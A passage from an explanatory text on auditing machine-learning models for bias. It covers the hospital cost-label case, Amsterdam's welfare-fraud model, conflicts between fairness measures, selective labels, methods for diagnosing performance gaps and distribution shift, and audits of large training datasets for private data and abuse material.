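|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5 | 18.7 | 10.5 | 14.1 |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2 | 21.5 | 13.0 | 21.0 |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1 | 18.2 | 14.8 | 26.7 |

Changing the label nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients, from 14.1 to 26.7 percent. Since nothing else about the training changed, this is stronger evidence than the cost comparison alone that the label was the problem. It also gives a better idea than the simulation of what a hospital could achieve with a different label. The three models differed much less in how well they predicted each outcome, so a developer who looked only at predictive performance would have had little reason to question using cost as the label.

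The fault could also have been harmless if doctors, who made the final decisions for most patients, had corrected it, but they corrected very little. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3 percent, and picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have given 26.9 percent.

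The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own dataset of 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined health and cost, and the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

### What access to the label made possible

An outsider with only the scores and the health records could have found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, but could only have guessed whether the cause was too few Black patients in the training data, a misleading input or the label. Obermeyer and colleagues knew what the software predicted and had records of both cost and health, so they could show that it predicted cost accurately but not health. They got the data through a hospital that used the software and had no contact with the manufacturer until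 they had finished.

A much larger study shows how hard it is to diagnose a disparity without a second outcome. In *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024) used 10.6 million hospital discharges in Maryland and Florida to test three models that estimate a patient's risk of being readmitted within 30 days. False positive rates were higher for Black patients, and false negative rates were higher for white patients. The researchers conclude that these error rates can detect a disparity but cannot explain it, because readmission reflects people's access to care as well as their illness. They compared the predictions only with recorded readmissions, which are what the models predict, and had no separate measure of need.

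### Amsterdam's welfare model

Officials in Amsterdam can ask welfare applicants for bank statements, summon them to meetings and visit their homes. In 2019, the city began work on a model called Smart Check, which would replace caseworkers in selecting which applications to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those cases, and avoid bias. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, examined the results in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (2025).

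Amsterdam's welfare model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). It used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The training label recorded whether an application had been "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted was open to interpretation. If caseworkers had applied this label more readily to foreign applicants, the model would have learned to do the same. More than half of the training cases had the label, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of the welfare population.

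Lighthouse Reports published these figures, in percent, for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58 | 53.04 |
| False discovery rate | 39.60 | 33.33 |
| False positive rate | 25.86 | 43.88 |

These are enough to reconstruct the whole confusion matrix. Among Dutch applicants, the model flagged 34.58 percent, and 39.60 percent of those flags were wrong, so it wrongly flagged 13.70 percent of all Dutch applicants. That group makes up 25.86 percent of the Dutch applicants who were not worth investigating, who must therefore be 13.70/0.2586, or 53 percent, of the total. The base rate is the remaining 47 percent. The same calculation gives a base rate of 60 percent for non-Dutch applicants. For every 1,000 people in each group:

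| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating, flagged | 209 | 353 |
| Worth investigating, missed | 261 | 244 |
| Not worth investigating, flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Not worth investigating, left alone | 393 | 226 |

The base rates depend on the caseworkers' judgement and are not rates of fraud. They are close to the rate in the training data and far above the rate that caseworkers flagged in the population.

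Whether the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants depends on the measure. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, those who were not Dutch were much more likely to face an investigation. But flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often. To spread needless investigations evenly, the city chose a third measure, the *false positive share*, which is the percentage of everyone in a group who were wrongly flagged. It was 13.70 percent for Dutch applicants and 17.68 percent for non-Dutch applicants.

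### The first test, the repair and the pilot

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city also checked its caseworkers and found that they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens.

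The data scientists reweighted the training data to correct the bias by nationality. Among applicants labelled as worth investigating, they gave non-Western people less weight and Western people more, and they did the opposite among the other applicants. For example, if 60 of 100 people in a group have the label, counting each of them as 0.83 of a person and each of the other 40 as 1.25 makes the model train as if only half the group had it. After the reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants in the test data had almost the same false positive share. The gap between men and women remained, and full-time parents fared worse relative to other applicants than before.

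In 2023 the city ran a pilot in which the model screened nearly 1,600 new applications, and its flags could lead to real investigations. (Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the official Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry gives April to July.) The model was biased again, but in the opposite direction. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than foreign ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding real problems. The city ended the project that November, after spending roughly half a million euros, and went back to using caseworkers.

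### Why nobody could explain the reversal

The reporters could not say what had reversed the bias. The reweighted model had given balanced results on the earlier applications, so something must have been different in the pilot. For example, the new applicants may have been unlike the earlier ones, or staff may have judged cases differently once their decisions had consequences.

Chance could also explain the difference. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of the men. If the rate for women were 22 percent higher, it would be 18.3 percent, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.3 to 6.9 percentage points, which includes zero.

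The reversed bias in the pilot may be connected to the threshold for flagging applicants, because the share of a group that is wrongly flagged depends on that threshold. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low for a population with far fewer problem cases than the training data, but it treats this as a separate, easily solved problem. At the threshold the city used, the original model wrongly flagged a larger share of non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. If it had flagged everybody, it would have wrongly flagged 53 percent of the Dutch applicants in the table and only 40 percent of the others, so the order has to switch somewhere in between. An overly low threshold could therefore have reversed the gap in the pilot without any change in how the model ranked people. Whether it did depends on the base rates in the pilot.

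An investigator with individual records could apply several thresholds to both sets of applicants and ask one team to judge a mixture of old and new cases. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that European privacy law prevented the city from sharing such records with the reporters. Instead, the reporters wrote tests and city staff ran them, returning only totals. These were confusion matrices for the training, first-test and pilot data, before and after reweighting, split by eight traits such as gender and Dutch citizenship.

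Totals for one trait at a time cannot show how the model treated a group such as foreign women. Hans de Zwart, an adviser to the city, had warned before the pilot that reweighting by nationality might leave such a group worse off. The reporters also had to trust the city's numbers. They saw no sign of tampering, but the city could not reproduce its split between training and test data, and some results for the reweighted model differed from the city's earlier bias report by more than rounding could explain.

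### What cannot be equal at once

Disputes about which measure to use are older than Smart Check. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high score was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 why both sides could be correct, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) restates her result.

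It concerns the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR) and precision, another name for the positive predictive value (PPV), which is one minus the false discovery rate. Call the base rate *p*, and take a group of *N* people:

1. *pN* people have the predicted outcome. The model flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them, and these are the true positives.
2. For every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. With a precision of two thirds, for example, there is half a false positive for each true one.
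3. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The Amsterdam figures fit the formula. For Dutch applicants, 0.470/0.530 × 0.396/0.604 × 0.444 is about 0.26, and for the other applicants, 0.597/0.403 × 0.333/0.667 × 0.592 is about 0.44.

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, the last two factors are equal, so the false positive rates can match only if *p*/(1 − *p*) also matches, which requires equal base rates. *When base rates differ, precision, the false positive rate and the false negative rate cannot all be equal across the groups.* The only exceptions are models whose flags are all correct or all wrong. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a similar proof based on Bayes' rule.

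Any two of the three measures can still be equal across groups. With Amsterdam's base rates, a model could have a false positive rate of 30 percent and a false negative rate of 50 percent in both groups, but its precision would then be 60 percent for Dutch applicants and 71 percent for the others.

Requiring a model to flag the same share of people in each group creates a further conflict. The share flagged is *p*(1 − FNR) + (1 − *p*)FPR, where *p* is the group's base rate. If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, their shares can be equal only when 1 − FNR equals FPR. The model then flags people with and without the outcome equally often, so its flags are useless for predicting the outcome. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) summarises the known results that, when base rates differ, each of equal flagging, equal error rates and calibration conflicts with the other two.

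Lighthouse Reports goes further than this. It calls it mathematically guaranteed that, with different base rates, narrowing the gap in false positive rates will widen the gap in false discovery rates, in the share flagged, or in both. The identity rules out closing every gap completely, but several can narrow together. Suppose that a better model flags 318 of the 470 Dutch applicants worth investigating and 159 of the other 530, while nothing changes for non-Dutch applicants. The gaps, in percentage points, become:

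| | Original model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 18 | 14 |
| False negative rate | 15 | 9 |
| False discovery rate | 6 | 0 |
| Share flagged | 18 | 5 |

This requires a model that distinguishes Dutch cases more accurately, which may need better data. If the city can only move thresholds, the reporters' description is much more accurate. Lowering the threshold for Dutch applicants would raise their false positive rate towards that of the others, but it would usually also raise their false discovery rate (the share of flags that are wrong), which was already higher than the others'. The reweighting similarly narrowed the gap in false positive rates but widened the gap in false discovery rates.

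The identity also affects how to interpret a difference in error rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calculates error rates for a perfectly calibrated score in two groups with base rates of 50 and 30 percent. At any threshold applied to both groups, the group with the higher base rate has a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern. In Maryland, 12.8 percent of Black patients and 11.1 percent of white patients returned to hospital, and in Florida the figures were 17.1 and 13.9 percent. Base rates may therefore explain part of the gap in error rates, but probably not all of it, since the models were also less well calibrated for Black patients.

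Which measure should take priority depends on the use, as with the hospital models in KAISEN. For detention, where a false positive locks up someone who would not have offended, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false positive rates. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using them to measure fairness, even for courts. It also points out that base rates in criminal justice differ far more between men and women than between racial groups, so the conflict between measures is not confined to race.

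### Outcomes that nobody observes

Obermeyer and colleagues could follow the health of every patient, whether or not the software had picked them. In many settings, though, outcomes are missing under one of the possible decisions. Such outcomes are called *selective labels*. A bank sees repayment only if it makes the loan, an employer sees job performance only if it hires the candidate, and a court sees whether a defendant returns for trial only if it grants bail (Wei, 2020, *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*). *Ground(less) Truth* describes the same problem in child welfare, where some outcomes are known only for families that officials decided to investigate.

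Smart Check had this problem in both its training data and its pilot. The training data covered only people the city had already chosen to investigate, so the model had no examples of applicants who had never aroused suspicion. In the pilot, enforcement staff checked the applications that the model flagged, while ordinary benefits staff handled the rest and could refer a case for investigation but did not have to. Problems in unflagged applications could therefore easily go unnoticed.

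The share flagged, the false discovery rate and the city's false positive share require outcomes only for the people the model flagged. To calculate false positive and false negative rates, an investigator also needs outcomes for everyone the model did not flag. Lighthouse Reports counted an unflagged applicant as a true negative if caseworkers agreed that no investigation was needed, which is weaker evidence than an investigation that found nothing.

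A common statistical correction for missing labels is to give extra weight to examined people who resemble those nobody examined. This fails if officials never examine a certain kind of person, because then no examined person resembles them. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often do not work even when the data include everything that influenced the decision. They propose filling in some of the missing labels using cases on which experts consistently agree. However, experts may also agree because they share a prejudice.

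Random checks of unflagged cases provide better evidence of what a model misses. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 benefit applications, and the agency investigates them and finds a real problem in 60. If the agency doesn't examine the other 900 and records them as clean, the false negative rate appears to be zero. The agency then investigates 90 of the 900 at random and finds problems in 6. This suggests that there are about 60 problems among all 900, so the model missed about 60 of 120, a false negative rate of 50 percent. With so few checks, the 95 percent interval runs from about 32 to 67 percent. Comparing the rates for two groups would require many more checks.

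Random checks largely burden people who have done nothing wrong. In this example, 84 people go through an investigation only for measurement. Random checks also find fewer problems. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to look for fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. In 2024/25 the model was about three times as effective at finding fraud risk as a random sample, according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, so an official who checks requests at random would find roughly a third as much. The bank in the earlier example ran the same kind of check when it granted loans to 100 people regardless of their scores, and the trial led to 12 defaults on loans that the model would have refused.

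Amsterdam decided to try random checks after abandoning Smart Check. The city's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 letter to the city council, announced a pilot that would add random checks to the usual investigations based on suspicion, to find out whether bias influences whom the city's own staff investigate.

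## What a performance gap between groups can and cannot show

Random checks might have given Amsterdam better outcome data, but even complete data would not make a gap in error rates easy to interpret. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl and colleagues argue that such gaps are normal even when developers have done good work, so a gap alone does not show that they, for example, collected too little data on one group. The paper considers the best possible predictor, which gives each person a risk equal to the share of people with the same recorded traits who have the outcome. More data or a better algorithm could not improve on it. If two groups' data differ, even this predictor will usually perform better on one group than the other.

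### A gap from the mix alone

Suppose a model sorts patients into two bins based on their recorded traits. In both group A and group B, 10 percent of patients in the low-risk bin and 50 percent of those in the high-risk bin have a disease. But 90 percent of group A is in the low-risk bin, while group B is split evenly between the two.

The best the model can do in the low-risk bin is to predict that nobody has the disease, which is right 90 percent of the time. In the high-risk bin, any prediction is right half the time. The best possible accuracy is therefore:

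- for group A, 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 50 = 86 percent
- for group B, 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70 percent

The whole 16-point gap comes from the mix of patients. If an investigator draws a sample of group A with half its members in each bin, accuracy for that sample is also 70 percent and the gap disappears. More records from group B would not improve accuracy, because the model already estimates the risk in each bin correctly. A new blood test that separated the sick from the healthy in the high-risk bin would improve it, most of all for group B.

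### Four ways in which groups can differ

Pfohl and colleagues describe the possible differences with causal graphs. In a causal graph, an arrow means that one variable directly affects another, and the arrows never form a loop. The variables are the covariates *X* (the recorded traits that the model uses), the label *Y* and the group *A*. High blood pressure helps to cause strokes, so the arrow runs *X* → *Y* when a model predicts strokes from blood pressure. Pneumonia causes a shadow on an X-ray, so the arrow runs *Y* → *X* when a model detects pneumonia from X-rays. A double-headed arrow stands for an unrecorded factor, such as poverty, that affects a variable and is more common in one group. The graphs do not treat group membership as a direct cause of anything.

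- *Covariate shift* (*A* ↔ *X* → *Y*). The groups have different traits, but people with the same traits have the same risk. In CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, Black patients are on average five to eight years younger than white and Asian patients. If age affected everyone's risk in the same way, a model that predicted disease from age would face a covariate shift.
- *Outcome shift* (*X* → *Y* ↔ *A*). The groups have the same traits, but people with the same traits have different outcomes, or different recorded outcomes. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes disease labels that a language model extracts from radiologists' reports, with better results in some languages than in others. Two patients with identical lungs could then get different labels.
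- *Label shift* (*A* ↔ *Y* → *X*). The disease is more common in one group, but it looks the same in both. Poor access to healthcare could cause such a difference, and so could physiology. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) points out that some differences in prevalence are not unfair.
- *Presentation shift* (*Y* → *X* ↔ *A*). The disease is equally common in both groups but looks different. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives the example of a group whose members get their diagnosis later, so that their X-rays show a more advanced stage of the same condition.

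Real data can combine several of these. None of the four guarantees that the best predictor performs equally well on both groups by every measure, although label shift comes closest. Suppose a certain shadow appears on the X-rays of 80 percent of sick people and 10 percent of healthy people in both groups, and a model flags everyone who has it. Its false positive and false negative rates are then the same for both groups. But if 10 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other are sick, its accuracy is 89 percent for the first and 85 percent for the second. Its precision also differs, because of the conflict between fairness measures. A model given each patient's group could adjust for the different base rates, but its error rates would then generally differ between the groups.

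### Controlled evaluation

To find out whether the mix accounts for a gap, Pfohl and colleagues compare each group with a version of the whole population reweighted to resemble it. The procedure for a group *a* is:

1. Choose a control variable *V*, which can be the covariates, the label or the model's score.
2. Estimate each person's probability of belonging to group *a* given *V*, usually with a second model. This probability is the person's weight, *w* = P(*A* = *a* | *V*).
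3. Calculate the model's average performance over everybody, using these weights. Call the result *M*.
4. Subtract it from the group's actual performance:

*T* = (average performance in group *a*) − *M*

If *T* is zero, the difference in *V* is enough to explain the group's performance. If each group in the earlier example has 1,000 patients, the low-risk bin holds 900 from A and 500 from B, and the high-risk bin holds 100 from A and 500 from B. To match group B, we give each patient in the low-risk bin a weight of 500/1,400 and each patient in the high-risk bin a weight of 500/600. This splits the weighted population evenly between the bins, so *M* is 70 percent and *T* is zero.

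Now suppose that in the high-risk bin 30 percent of group A and 70 percent of group B have the disease. Of the 600 people in the bin, 380 are sick, so a model without group information is most accurate if it predicts disease for all of them. Its overall accuracy is 84 percent for group A and 80 percent for group B, so group A still looks better off. But a population matched to group A would have an accuracy of 87.3 percent, so *T* is −3.3 points. The control reveals a real problem that the raw gap does not show, since the model is wrong about 70 percent of the group A patients in the high-risk bin.

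A nonzero *T* means different things depending on the control. If the model does not use group membership, controlling for covariates tests whether people with the same recorded traits have the same chance of the outcome in every group. Controlling for the label tests whether sick people get similar scores in every group, and whether healthy people do too. Controlling for the score tests whether people with equal scores have the outcome equally often in every group, the comparison Obermeyer and colleagues made for the hospital software. The table shows which control accounts for the gap when the model is the best possible.

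| | Covariates | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outcome shift | No | No | If the model uses group membership |
| Label shift | No | If the model does not use group membership | If the model uses group membership |
| Presentation shift | No | No | If the model uses group membership |

Pfohl and colleagues checked these predictions on artificial data. For each kind of shift, and for some combinations, they simulated 70,000 people, trained models on 50,000 and tested them on the rest. The results largely agreed with the theory. Controlling for covariates removed the gap under covariate shift. In models that weren't given group membership, controlling for the label removed the gap only under label shift. Telling the model which group each person belonged to generally improved its predictions, except under covariate shift, where membership adds no information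 beyond the other traits.

They then used Californian census records from 2013 to 2018 for two tasks. The first was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, as 20 percent of Hispanic people and 50 percent of white people did. The second was to predict whether a person on a low income had public health insurance, as 29 percent of Asian people and 51 percent of Black people did. For income, covariates such as occupation, education and working hours explained much of the gap between racial and ethnic groups, and adding race and ethnicity to the model helped only a little. For public insurance, covariates generally did not explain the gaps, and adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. People with the same recorded traits therefore seem to have had different chances of having public insurance, depending on their group. This result is evidence against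 covariate shift, but it does not identify the cause, because the true causal graph is unknown and outcome, label and presentation shift can all produce the same result.

### When a model does worse in a new place

Comparing two groups resembles comparing the people a model was trained on with the people it later meets. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide the resulting drop in performance into the effect of seeing different people and the effect of a changed relationship between traits and outcomes. The relationship can only be compared for kinds of people who appear in both places. Their method therefore constructs a shared population, made up mostly of people who are common in both, and moves from the training population to the new one in three steps:

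1. Keep the old relationship between traits and outcomes, and change the mix of people from the training population to the shared one.
2. Keep the shared mix, and change the old relationship to the new one.
3. Keep the new relationship, and change the mix from the shared population to the new one.

Each step's share of the drop is the change in error at that step, and the three shares add up to the whole drop. To build the shared population, Cai and colleagues train another model to predict which place a person comes from, then give the most weight to people whose origin is hard to predict.

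Suppose the two-bin model was built for a town with group A's mix and then moves to a town with group B's mix, where its error in the high-risk bin is 60 percent instead of 50. Overall error rises from 14 to 35 percent. By the formula that Cai and colleagues use, about 79 percent of the shared population is in the low-risk bin, and the three steps account for about 4, 2 and 15 points of the rise. The changed relationship accounts for only 2 points because few people in the shared population are in the high-risk bin. It would account for 5 points if measured over the new town's mix. The size of each share therefore depends on the population used for the comparison, though Cai and colleagues report that trying other definitions of the shared population made little difference to their conclusions.

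Each share suggests a different repair. In one test, a model trained to predict employment in West Virginia was 70 percent accurate there and 61 percent accurate in Maryland. The method correctly attributed much of the drop to a changed relationship between the recorded traits and employment. The researchers had deliberately left education out of the data, and Marylanders tend to be better educated. With education added, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70 percent. The method could not have identified education as the missing trait, so an analyst would have had to think of it.

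In two other tests, the problem was how people had been sampled. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under was 66 percent accurate on the general population, and most of the drop in accuracy came from people unlike any in its training data. Collecting data on all ages raised accuracy to 73 percent. In the other test, young people were only overrepresented in the training data, and reweighting the existing records raised accuracy from 69 to 80 percent without new data.

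An average drop can also hide a much larger one in part of the population. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, search for subgroups with a large drop and then test which variables could account for it. They applied this method to a model that predicts hospital readmission, built at an academic hospital and moved to one that mainly serves poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points overall, but by 15.4 points in a subgroup containing 42 percent of the new hospital's patients. The number of emergency visits was the leading explanation both for the change in the mix of patients and for the change in how patients' characteristics related to readmission. Singh and colleagues suspected that the variable meant something different at the two hospitals, and found that the hospitals had extracted it from their records in different ways. After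 they corrected this, the change in the mix of patients no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup. The researchers used the statistics to decide where to look, but they diagnosed the fault by examining how the hospitals had produced the data.

### What a controlled test can miss

A bad model can pass a controlled test. If someone swapped the codes for the two bins, the model would predict disease for everyone at low risk and for nobody at high risk. Its accuracy would fall to 14 percent for group A and 30 percent for group B, but *T* would still be zero for both, because patients in the same bin would get equally poor predictions whatever their group. A more likely fault is that the developers had little data on the kinds of patients who are common in group B. The model would predict just as poorly for the few such patients in group A, so controlling for covariates would make the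 gap disappear even though better data could have reduced it. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet separate poor fit from the errors that even the best predictor would make.

Controlling for covariates is also uninformative when the covariates reveal a person's group. Hardly anyone in the other groups is then comparable, and the test finds no remaining gap, whatever caused the original one. This matters for medical images, since neural networks can recognise patients' race from chest X-rays with high accuracy.

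Selection bias is harder still, because it can affect the test data in the same way as the training data. In one of the simulations, the dataset included 80 percent of the people without the outcome in each group, but only half of those with the outcome in the first group and a quarter in the second. A true risk of 50 percent would therefore appear as 38 percent in the first group and 24 percent in the second. A model that used group membership would learn these false risks and look accurate on test data collected in the same way. An investigator can correct the figures only with outside knowledge or an assumption about who is missing. Selection does less damage if it depends only on recorded traits and group membership, because the best predictor that uses both remains correct for the full population.

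### The dispute over chest X-rays

Some investigators treat a gap as sufficient reason for concern, whatever its cause. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines bias as a difference in performance. The researchers trained models on three public collections of about 700,000 X-rays in total and measured how often a model gave "no finding" for a patient who had a recorded disease. In the collection with the most detailed patient records, this happened more often to women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20 and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The models were also less likely to flag disease in members of these groups who had none recorded, so the researchers ruled out noise and concluded that the models selectively underdiagnosed them.

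Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, reply that a difference in the mix of patients would produce the same pattern. In CheXpert, 7 to 9 percent of women over 40 have no finding, depending on race, compared with 14 to 21 percent of women under 40. A model that uses one threshold for everyone will label more people healthy in a group with more healthy people, and some of the people it labels healthy will be sick.

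Their second objection concerns the labels. Suppose doctors often overlook disease in one group, and the training and test labels contain the same mistakes. A model that copies the doctors will appear to treat the groups equally, while a model that correctly spots the overlooked disease will appear to make errors. An investigator who interprets the gap as underdiagnosis by the model has to assume that the test labels are right. But the training labels come from the same source, so they would be right too, and the model could not have learned the bias from them.

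In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues tested the first objection on two of the collections by resampling the test data so that racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease. The table shows the percentage of sick patients the models classified as healthy and the percentage of pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) they missed.

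| | White, original | Black, original | White, matched | Black, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called healthy, CheXpert | 20 | 23 | 20 | 20 |
| Called healthy, MIMIC-CXR | 19 | 25 | 20 | 21 |
| Effusion missed, CheXpert | 23 | 29 | 22 | 28 |
| Effusion missed, MIMIC-CXR | 16 | 21 | 15 | 20 |

Matching removed nearly all the racial gap in "no finding" but left the gap in effusions almost unchanged, so each side was right about one of the two labels. The test does not settle the objection about labels, because the researchers used the recorded diagnoses to match disease rates. If doctors had overlooked disease in Black patients, the matched samples would contain the same mistakes. The trade magazine The Pathologist reports that the original researchers agreed with several of their critics' points in a reply.

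### Whether an unexplained gap is reason to act

The best argument for acting on a gap is that it affects patients whatever its cause. If a hospital uses a model to decide whom doctors see first, a sick patient labeled healthy goes to the back of the queue. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues consider this potentially worse than a wrong diagnosis, because a misdiagnosed patient at least sees a doctor, who may notice the mistake. Waiting for a causal explanation leaves such patients at risk, perhaps indefinitely if the necessary data do not exist.

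Explaining a gap also does not justify it. Occupation helped explain the gaps in the income task, but discrimination may have influenced who got which job. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* argues that every measure of bias depends on assumptions about which causal pathways are acceptable, and data alone cannot supply those assumptions. An analysis that controls for other factors can also use the wrong label. If the hospital software had been checked using cost as the label, it would have shown little gap between groups with the same score.

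The "four-fifths rule", a screening rule from American employment law, does not require an explanation for a gap between groups. A model fails if one group's rate of favourable predictions is less than about 80 percent of another's. Amsterdam's original welfare model would have failed, because it did not flag 47 percent of non-Dutch applicants, compared with 65 percent of Dutch applicants, a ratio of 0.72. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* describes the use of the rule on models that predict readmission after bowel cancer surgery. These models passed when Black patients were compared with white patients, even though error rates differed significantly between racial groups. They failed only for a mixed "Other" category, which contained less than 6 percent of the patients, some of whom may have been misclassified. The rule is useful for deciding which models to examine,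 but it can miss differences in error rates.

The best reason to find the cause of a performance gap before trying to fix it is that the wrong fix may do nothing or make matters worse. Bernhardt and colleagues note that new weights or thresholds can correct for a different mix of patients, while systematic mislabelling may require experts to label the images again. Adjusting thresholds to match biased labels would make the groups' results look equal but leave the overlooked patients untreated. Even Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues doubt that it is right to equalise error rates by making a model worse for one group.

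These arguments concern different decisions, so they conflict less than they seem to. A large, statistically reliable gap is enough reason for a hospital to stop using a model for triage, or to have doctors check its "no finding" results. But to choose between collecting data from more patients, measuring another trait and correcting the labels, the hospital needs to know which kind of shift it is dealing with.

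## Examining the training data

To find out why a model does worse for some patients, a hospital can examine the model's training records. This dataset audit checks where the records came from, who is missing, how people assigned the labels, and whether the set contains duplicates, private documents or illegal material. In the bank's case, an auditor would count the loans from each town and ask every branch what it records as a default, which would expose the branch with the two-day rule. Duplicates matter because a borrower who appears five times has five times the influence on training. If one copy is in the training data and another is in the test data, the model can get that test case right just by memorising it.

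### Estimating what is in a set too large to read

A bank could have someone read its loan records. The collections behind image generators and language models contain billions of items, so auditors have to estimate what is in them:

1. Draw a random sample of *n* items from the whole set of *N*.
2. Run automated detectors over the sample to pick out possible hits.
3. Have people check the hits, and count the *k* that are real.
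4. Multiply *k* by *N*/*n*. For something rare, the 95 percent interval is roughly *N*/*n* × (*k* ± 1.96√*k*).

This interval accounts only for sampling error. The estimate is a minimum unless people also check some of the items that the detectors did not flag.

Auditors who don't check an automated detector against human labels can get a very wrong estimate. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, labelled 955 random web images by hand and found watermarks on 106 of them, or 11 percent. They then ran several automated detectors on the same images. One had been 97 percent accurate on a standard test set, but fewer than half of the images it flagged in this sample had a watermark, and it missed nearly half of the watermarked images. Another flagged about 717 images, so an auditor who trusted it would have estimated that 75 percent had watermarks. The detectors tended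 to mistake any text in an image for a watermark. An auditor with a hand-labelled sample can correct the estimate by multiplying the share of images flagged by the detector's precision (the share of flagged images that really have a watermark), then dividing by the share of watermarked images it finds. For the second detector, this correction reduces the estimate from 75 percent to 11 percent.

### The CommonPool privacy audit

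Those images came from CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion links to web images with captions. Researchers released it in 2023 for training models that connect images with text, and people have downloaded it more than two million times. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, searched it for personal information. In April 2025 they downloaded a random 0.1 percent, or 12.8 million samples, extracted any text from the images, and ran a detector for personal details such as names, addresses and card numbers. The detector often flagged random digits as account numbers, so they counted only items they had confirmed by eye. They found credit cards with their security codes, passports, driving licences and children's birth certificates.

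To find résumés, the researchers searched the extracted text for words such as "resume" and "cover letter", which produced 3,634 downloadable images. Of these, 805 were legible and not obviously fake. For 168, the researchers found a real person online, usually on LinkedIn, who matched the document in at least three details. Scaling up by 1,000 gives 168,000 résumés, and the formula above gives a range of about 143,000 to 193,000. The published range is wider, at 136,000 to 200,000, because the researchers applied a Bonferroni correction. The true number is probably higher, since they searched mainly in English, dropped anyone without a public profile, and could not open the 21 percent of links that no longer worked.

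The researchers also tested CommonPool's download program, which by default blurs faces at positions marked by a face detector. They ran a second detector on 100,000 random images, and in 1,445 of them it reported a face where the first had found none. Checking by hand, they confirmed human faces in 854 and found that the rest were drawings or mistakes. This implies that the program leaves faces unblurred in between 100 and 119 million images in the full set. Most of these faces are small, so many may be hard to recognise, but the estimate leaves out any face that both detectors missed.

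Hong and colleagues had less success finding where the documents came from. The Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had records for only 70 of the 168 résumés. They traced one document with a social security number to a social media account in the person's own name, but CommonPool's copy came from a different site, so deleting the original post would not have removed that copy.

### Abuse material in LAION-5B

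Random sampling works badly for finding very rare material. LAION-5B, a set of 5.8 billion image links, contained 1,008 live links to suspected child sexual abuse images. A random sample of 12.8 million links would have included about two of them on average, with an 11 percent chance of including none.

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, found child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in training data mainly by matching images against known files. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes, short codes computed from these files. Identical files have identical hashes, so a researcher can find a known image without looking at it. Thiel also used perceptual hashes, which can match altered copies, and classifiers that suggested new candidates for outside experts to verify.

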